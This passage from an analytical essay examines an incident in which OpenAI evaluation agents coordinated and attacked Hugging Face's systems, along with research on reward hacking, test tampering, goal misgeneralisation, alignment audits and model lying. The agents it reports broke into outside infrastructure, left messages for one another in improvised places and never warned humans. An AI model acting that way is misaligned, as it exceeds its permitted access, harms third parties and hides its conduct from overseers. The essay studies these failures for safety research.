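Neither investigation tested this explanation. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers, and Wijk and colleagues never got to question it. OpenAI created a new evaluation after the incident and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness of OpenAI's products. But this changed the agents' instructions and the software around them, not what they believed about the grader. An agent might still have wanted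 to cheat but given more weight to a clear rule against it.

GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, so researchers could try the experiment on it in a sealed environment with imitations of the outside systems. The writer Venkatesh Rao proposes a similar experiment in his newsletter Contraptions, in a post labelled as AI-assisted. He suggests changing what agents believe about the grader without changing the grader itself.

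A message saying "only the flag counts" might sound like permission to cheat, so it would be better to change the paper and instructions the agents read. Both groups would get the same rule, that they must use only the named flaw, but one group would read that a grader checks the whole record and the other that it checks only the flag. Højmark and colleagues took the same approach when they taught copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader wanted.

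The researchers would also have to decide what counts as stopping. Submitting an answer normally ends an agent's run, so an agent that submits its flag can't attack anything afterwards, whatever it wants. To find out whether it still has a reason to attack, they would have to confirm to the agent that it had passed and let it keep working. That would amount to Ward and colleagues' guaranteed-outcome test, with the passing score as the outcome.

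The experiment would also need many separate groups, because agents on a board influence one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, but they were all reading the same messages, so their decisions were not independent. Some groups should learn the truth at the start and others only once an attack is under way, since an agent that would never have begun an attack if told the truth at the start might still continue one it had already joined.

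An agent that cared only about its own score would probably have stopped if told the truth, because it could have passed at once. But some agents took risks with their own runs to get information for others. One of them, under pressure to end its run early, reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero and that the sacrifice was therefore rational. Low chances explain why it had little to lose, but not why it saw the sacrifice as worth making. It must also have given some weight to the other agents' success, or to doing what the group asked. If it wanted the others to pass, telling it the truth in private might not have been enough, and everyone on the board would have had to know.

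One small piece of evidence from the incident itself suggests that the attack was only a means to an end. A leading coordinator of the agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack after other agents looked and found no connection. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

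### Habits from training

OpenAI looked for the behaviour's origins in training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded for it. Over part of a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. In rare cases, they also learned to leave messages for one another in improvised places.

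The economist Christian Catalini prefers this kind of explanation. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes him as writing, "There's no evil intent," and he said that the agents were solving the problem that developers had repeatedly trained them on. Wijk and colleagues don't allege evil intent either, and saying that the agents were solving a problem already attributes a goal to them.

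In a stricter version of the explanation, which leaves out goals, the agents probed and shared because training had reinforced both, much as the wired robot takes the bridge whenever the signal shows "open". This version predicts that agents would probe and share even with no strict grader in mind, and that learning the truth about the grader wouldn't stop them. The messages in training give the first prediction some support, but the second is untested.

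The rise during training isn't evidence for habits over goals, because reinforcement learning can strengthen either. Later checkpoints of o3, for example, sided more with whatever they believed the grader wanted. Habit seems to explain the beginning of the incident best, when agents that were stuck started looking around and found each other's messages. It explains what came next less well, because an agent with a habit of taking shortcuts should have taken the shortest one available and submitted the flag.

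### The stories agents tell themselves

Rao accepts that the agents had a false belief, but he thinks it was part of a larger story. He compares them to James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, who drives past a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. Rao argues that the agents similarly turned a remark in a paper about grading into an imagined world of poisoned agents, clean records and sacrifices for the collective, and then acted on it.

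He gives an example from OpenAI's account, in which an agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a deadline, and the first wrote that authorisation had arrived and went ahead. It had gained no new access, only a new description of its situation. An ordinary false belief that the other agent had the authority to give permission can also explain this.

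Rao's account predicts that the wording of the agents' messages matters even when the facts stay the same. To test this, he suggests removing the social vocabulary from the messages and keeping the factual content. For example, "you are poisoned, so sacrifice yourself for the collective" could become "your flag appears in your record, and ending your run now would produce data for other runs". If the agents were acting only on beliefs about the grader and a wish for passing scores, they should volunteer about as often after either message. They should volunteer less often after the second if the story also influenced them. Nobody seems to have run this test.

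The comparison with Mitty fits the belief about the grader poorly, though. The instructions said that agents would fail if they used another approach, so it was reasonable to expect someone to check. The comparison better fits some agents' belief that Hugging Face might host part of the grader or the programs they had to attack. In the case of the programs, Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine whether the agents had any good reason to think so.

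### What people at OpenAI decided

Eryk Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that human decisions explain the attack. OpenAI switched off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them impossible tasks and left them a route to the internet. In his view, the agents' reasoning is a search through text, shaped by training that rewarded whatever wording tended to lead to correct answers. He also says the 1,200 agents are one model running 1,200 times. There were two models, but his point is still a good reason not to treat the agents' accounts of their motives as 1,200 independent pieces of evidence.

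He overstates the first decision. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, but Wijk and colleagues understand that the main model had been through safety training, and a few agents held back on ethical grounds. The evidence for the second decision is strong. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the test. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

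Salvaggio's account and the investigators' explain different things. Impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a way out explain why the attack happened in OpenAI's evaluation rather than in ordinary use. They don't explain why agents that already had the right flag attacked a company instead of submitting it, because these conditions would have been the same if the agents had known the truth about the grader. The experiment on beliefs about the grader would therefore test Salvaggio's account too. If groups that knew the truth attacked just as often, the conditions and the training would be enough to explain the attack without the false belief.

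### Whether the agents were like people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations", casting two agents as Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Critics accused him of treating software as people. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he replied that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and motivation when the behaviour made no sense without it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with Patel's essay but took no part in the investigation, told Axios that the agents aren't humans, but that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without such language.

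The blogger Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends anthropomorphizing agents as a way to predict what they will do. He argues that someone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like would expect them to cooperate, divide into planners and workers, make sacrifices for the group and sometimes refuse, while someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new theory for each thing they did. He doesn't think this requires any claim about their inner lives. Like Dennett, he uses a chess program (Stockfish) as his example.

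The Stockfish example is good, but it supports a narrower claim than Goedecke's conclusion. Stockfish isn't much like a person, but it has something like a goal and chooses moves that serve it, which is enough for Dennett's intentional stance and for interpretationism. To support the stronger claim, Goedecke needs cases in which the agents resembled people in ways we wouldn't expect from a goal and some beliefs alone. Helping others to one's own disadvantage might be one. But OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the agents' collaboration grew out of that training. Testing a similar model without it would help show whether the collaboration came from the training or from a broader resemblance to people.

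In other respects the agents were less like people. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that considered it and none that did it. They also noticed no agents that left the work to others and benefited from the results, which would be remarkable in a group of 1,200 people. Someone who expected human-like behaviour could answer that people also keep quiet under group pressure. But the description "human-like" doesn't rule out much if it covers cooperation, refusal, reporting and silence.

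The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the comparison with people altogether. Axios quotes him as saying that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". According to Gizmodo, he also worries that Patel's language distracts from OpenAI's poor containment of the agents and could lead people to think that AI systems are conscious and deserve rights. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, likewise warns that words such as "wanting" can bring in assumptions about sentience, and that they draw attention away from OpenAI's failures. Such words may affect readers in these ways, but explaining the attack by a goal and a false belief doesn't require the agents to feel anything, and whom to hold responsible is a separate question.

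Seth's comparison of the agents to water is less convincing. Water runs down any channel open to it. These agents could have submitted a correct flag at any time, but many held it back because of what they had read about a grader. Seth could rightly say that the text of the paper was just another input to a computation, but describing the agents as code following its course doesn't identify which input to change to make them behave differently. The investigators' explanation identifies that input as what the agents had read about the grader.

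## What these explanations support in claims about safety and responsibility

Even if OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of a false belief about a grader, a model without that belief might not be safe, and OpenAI might still be responsible for the damage. Evidence for attributing a belief, goal or intention to an agent can be good enough for one purpose but too weak for another.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes edits the tests its code has to pass, and an observer says the agent wants a passing score. The observer could use this attribution in five ways.

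| Use | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Summarising what the agent did | The goal describes the record more briefly than a list of actions would |
| Predicting similar tasks | The pattern holds across a fair sample of such tasks |
| Predicting new kinds of task | Rival goals fail where they predict something different, and the observer knows what the agent will believe |
| Choosing a remedy | Changing the goal or belief changes the behaviour |
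| Certifying safety or assigning blame | For safety, that the agent is very unlikely to do serious harm wherever people use it. For blame, what the agent believed and intended on one occasion, and who else could have prevented the harm |

An attribution can predict an agent's behavior on similar tasks without being true, as the estimate on the wired robot's screen predicts its route without affecting it. How far to trust the prediction depends on how many tasks the observer has seen. If an agent leaves the tests alone on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, it probably tampers less than once in every 1,000 tasks, because an agent that tampered at that rate would have such a clean record only about 5% of the time. But over a million tasks, the agent could still tamper with hundreds of tests. The calculation also applies only to tasks like those in the sample.

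Findings about one model also can't be assumed to hold for a new one. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the organisation would prioritise studying how scheming arises, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

Developers need to know what produced the behaviour to choose a remedy. If the agent edits tests because it believes they are faulty, telling it they are correct should help. If it wants a passing score, that message won't help, and training it with a stricter grader might only make its tampering less visible. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) asks developers to be clear about whether they expect a training change to affect a model's actions or its motivations, and to be humble about predicting changes in motivation.

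Blame concerns a single act, whereas a safety certificate covers everything the agent might do. Investigators could therefore learn enough to say that an agent knowingly broke a rule once, but still not know what it will do next.

### From a good record to a claim of safety

Suppose another coding agent has never edited a test, and its developer wants to let it work unsupervised. The developer might argue as follows:

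1. The agent's record supports the claim that it wants to write code that really works.
2. That goal caused its good behaviour.
3. The goal will still guide the agent when nobody is checking its work.
4. The agent will believe, in that situation, that leaving the tests alone serves the goal.
5. So it will leave the tests alone.

#### Whether the record supports the goal

A model with a less reassuring goal could produce the same record. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that sees it could write the expected test results directly into its code but decides against it because a grader would probably catch this. The model is seeking reward but behaves as its developers intended. A model that wants the code to work would leave the same record, and the reward-seeking model would act differently only if it thought no grader would notice.

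*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training leaves a model's motivations even less determined than its actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that whatever makes reward-seeking plausible also makes a family of similar goals plausible. These alternatives are worth taking seriously because, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems in their work, though they don't yet do so very coherently.

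Models may differ in this respect, so a developer has to test its own model. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it.

#### Whether the goal caused the behaviour

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) treats a pattern of computation as influential to the degree that it is counterfactually responsible for what the AI does. A pattern can become common in training without having much such influence.

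Suppose the agent writes "I want this to really work" in half of its practice attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 8 and the others earn 6, because the agent happens to write the sentence more often on easy tasks. If training repeats attempts in proportion to their reward, the share with the sentence rises from 50% to 8 / (8 + 6), or 57%, even though writing it did not increase the reward. An observer who read the agent's reasoning would see increasing evidence of a goal that might have no effect.

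This calculation is a simple case of the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it is associated with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features of a model's internal activity while the model trained on school maths problems. The reward depended only on correct answers, but the equation accurately described how the features changed. To find out whether the sentence matters, the developer would have to remove it from the agent's reasoning and see whether the agent starts to edit tests.

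#### Whether the goal will still guide the agent

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is the standard example of a goal that fits training but fails elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues, who ran those experiments in 2022, called the problem goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers didn't intend. Shah and colleagues argued in the same year that this can happen even when the developers have specified the reward correctly. This was the case in CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded for getting the coin.

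A reward that works well in one setting can also fail in another. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), simulated agents had artificial needs, and a computer search chose how much reward they got for satisfying each one. When agents trained with that reward in a version of the task that included a free action to reset their needs, their learning collapsed, and they did worse than agents rewarded only for the task.

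One remedy is to vary the training. The agent trained with coins in many places did go for the coin. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that variety always helps. It presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

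Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice runs, split evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 kinds, it can be reinforced in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards and doing it can be reinforced in all 10,000 runs either way. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach the same hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if the AI starts out very unlikely to do it.

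Varied training can eliminate a goal such as reaching the end of the level, which fails when the coin moves, but it may strengthen a goal that fits every training environment. The goal of writing code that works may also fit them all. Which of these two goals the agent ends up with would depend partly on how often the grader rewards code that doesn't work.

Good behaviour can also carry over to new settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, and a developer can't count on being able to measure a goal that nobody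 has thought of.

#### Whether the agent will see that the safe action serves the goal

An agent with the right goal can still do the wrong thing. When the technician secretly fixed the signal at "open", the delivery robot drove to closed bridges because it wanted a fast delivery. Bellot and colleagues' bounds show that an observer often can't tell from training what an agent will believe after such a change.

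Training can also make an agent worse at noticing that it should switch to another action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model could use a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When the switch appeared often enough in the training games, reinforcement learning improved the model's decisions and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The model seldom tried the hammer, so it seldom earned a reward for it, while the key kept earning rewards. Safe behaviour is often a rare switch of this kind, such as stopping to ask a person when a familiar method would do damage.

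#### What the conclusion still needs

The argument also assumes that the agent will act on what it believes, but the model that correctly reported walls and then walked into them didn't always do that. Even if each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66% if they are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they aren't. The agent might still behave safely if a premise is false, but the developer's argument would then give no reason to expect it.

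### Finding a harmful intention and failing to find one

One well-tested case is enough to show that an agent can act on a harmful intention, but harmless cases, however many, can't show that it never will. How much we can learn from a search for harmful intentions depends on how often it misses them and how often it raises false alarms.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents have a harmful intention, and that 30 of them fail an audit, along with 9 of the 900 harmless agents. Of the 39 agents that fail, 30 have a harmful intention, so failing raises the probability of one from 10% to 77%. Of the 961 that pass, 70 have a harmful intention, so passing lowers the probability only from 10% to 7%. A developer could reasonably delay a release because an agent failed the audit, but could hardly certify an agent because it passed.

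Real audits do miss problems. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a test in which existing auditing systems largely failed against models that researchers had trained to resist auditing. Positive findings also need checking. When Rosu and Wang rewarded an AI auditor for findings that looked concerning, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They had to include harmless models in its training to keep false alarms rare.

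If the audit in the example raised 90 false alarms instead of 9, 120 agents would fail it and only 30 of them (25%) would have a harmful intention. The asymmetry therefore holds only if investigators rule out ordinary explanations, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to do when a model resisted shutdown.

### Lying, deception and uncertain beliefs

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, as Sahbane and colleagues restate it, also requires an intention. One agent deceives another about a statement if:

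1. it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
2. the other agent falsely believes the statement, and
3. it doesn't believe the statement itself.

In a game against an attacker, a defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for acting in line with its strength, which a weak defender does by retreating. A weak defender scores 2 by standing firm, which prevents an attack, and only 1 by retreating. If the attacker were certain to hold back whatever the defender did, retreating would score 3, so the defender would retreat. By the guaranteed-outcome test, it therefore stands firm in order to prevent the attack. Because it also knows that it is weak, it deceives the attacker about its strength. A weak defender that believed it was strong could make the same move without deceiving anyone.

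Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method trained the agent as though it couldn't influence the other player's decision. This worked in the first game, but in the second the agent could earn points only by influencing the other player, so it learned nothing. The second method checked each new policy for deception and rejected those that failed, which left the agent free to influence others honestly. It worked in both games, but the researchers had to test every possible situation and know exactly what each player would do, which isn't possible with a language model.

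In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying in language models on 1,500 examples. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it as true. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In one conversation, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. In others, the researchers ask about the fact three times without that pressure, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they classify the model as having "no belief", and its statement can't count as a lie.

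Honesty is different from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 5%, and states this under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

The honesty score counts every case in which a model doesn't lie, including those where it avoids the question or has no consistent belief, so a model could improve its score by becoming evasive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 26.6% of cases, the lowest rate among the ten models in the main comparison, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet either avoided the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27%.

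Ren and colleagues also compared the automatic results with results based on their own labels for 150 examples, and these agreed 86.4% of the time. This comparison only tests whether the software read the answers correctly. A neutral answer still may not reveal what the model believed in the other conversation, where the pressure might have changed its belief. For example, Gemini seemed to change its belief about itself when a prompt called it Qwen. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim new evidence. They built the intention to mislead into scenarios such as a request for a press statement, and didn't test for it separately.

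One group of examples largely avoids the problem. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples give the model the relevant facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. The facts are in the same conversation as the false statement, so researchers don't have to ask for the model's belief separately. The model might still doubt those facts, but an honest mistake is much less likely.

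When it is unclear what the model believed, "the model said something false under pressure" is a safer claim than "the model lied". That claim is enough to warn users, because the statement is unreliable whatever the model believed. Choosing a remedy requires knowing more, because a model that lost track of the truth may need better information, while one that hid the truth needs different training.

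### When an agent is responsible for an outcome

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) uses causal models to define responsibility for an outcome. An agent is responsible if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. On this account, an AI system has control whenever its program is running correctly. Responsibility is weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

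The condition on belief would be circular as it stands, because it mentions responsibility. Beckers replaces it with a condition on probabilities. The agent must have thought that some alternative would make the outcome less likely, or that it would leave the outcome equally likely but make the agent less likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is then

degree = [P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | alternative)] + α × [P(action causes outcome) − P(alternative causes outcome)]

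The probabilities are the agent's own, and α sets the weight given to causing the outcome. The alternative is the option that makes the outcome least likely. If several options tie, it is the one least likely to cause the outcome. If the second bracket is negative, it counts as zero.

On Tuesday, the delivery robot took the bridge, believing there was a 10% chance that the bridge was closed. The delivery could not have failed if the robot had taken the road, so its degree of responsibility for the failure is 0.1 + 0.1α. Taking the bridge was certain to wake the residents and taking the road was certain not to, so its degree of responsibility for the noise is 1 + α. The robot is far more responsible for the noise than for the failed delivery, although it intended neither. On this definition, responsibility depends on what an agent foresees and could avoid, and doesn't require an intention.

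The formula for responsibility requires beliefs. The wired robot has control, because its program runs correctly. But if the number on its screen isn't a belief, the robot has no probabilities to put into the formula, and only the people who wired it could be responsible.

Several agents can be responsible for the same outcome. In one of Beckers's examples, two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither assassin alone could have prevented the death, but both are responsible. This holds even if each was certain that the other would shoot, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely.

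The same reasoning applies to the familiar excuse that if a developer hadn't released a dangerous system, a competitor would have released one that did the same harm. Even if that is true, the developer could have avoided being the one to cause the harm.

### How people divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and US to read stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and rate the blame on each party from 0 to 100. The stories varied in how much the user had decided.

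| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

When the roles were reversed, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at 94 on average. They therefore blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision.

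In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story who had either released the system despite finding in testing that it could attack banks, or failed to run the tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen to hack, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

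The way a story describes the AI also affects how much people blame the user. In the stories where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when the story divided the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, though the user did the same thing. These are opinions about invented cases, and a court would have to consider many other things.

### Whether talk of intentions protects companies

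Eryk Salvaggio, who argued in the dispute over Hugging Face that human decisions explained the attack, extends the argument to policy in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026). He objects to people in the industry who treat a model's intentions as the only explanation worth pursuing. He thinks this moves accountability from the design of the machine to the machine itself and encourages governments to regulate the product instead of the company. He says he often asks what a model is trying to do, but he wants designers also to ask where the "trying" came from.

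The study that included the developer is some evidence against the worry that people who see an AI as the main cause will excuse its developer. But every participant read exactly what the developer had done wrong. Salvaggio's concern is about accounts that leave this out, and Carro and Lagnado didn't compare stories with and without mentions of the AI's intentions. People blamed the user less when the story split the AI in two, which suggests that descriptions can shift responsibility even when the facts stay the same.

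Explanations by intention can still be true and worth using, since an agent's intention and a developer's responsibility can both be real. The calculating robot takes the bridge because it intends a fast delivery, and it can have that intention because the company chose its payoffs. Suppose the company knew about the noise and could have deducted 4 points for it. With that deduction, the bridge would be worth 5 instead of 9 after an "open" signal, and the robot would take the road, which is worth 6. By Beckers's conditions, both the company and the robot are responsible for the noise, and the robot's share doesn't reduce the company's.

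Someone can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it. Beckers mentions that a captain is responsible for whatever happens on the ship. The captain has this responsibility even if the sailors have intentions of their own.

Evidence of a harmful goal can make a developer more responsible. A company that releases an agent unchanged after learning that it will break rules to get a passing score expects more harm than a company that had good reason to think its agent safe. A company can also be responsible for choosing not to test, because it usually knows that testing would make harm less likely. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer that ran no tests about as much as the one that ignored the results.
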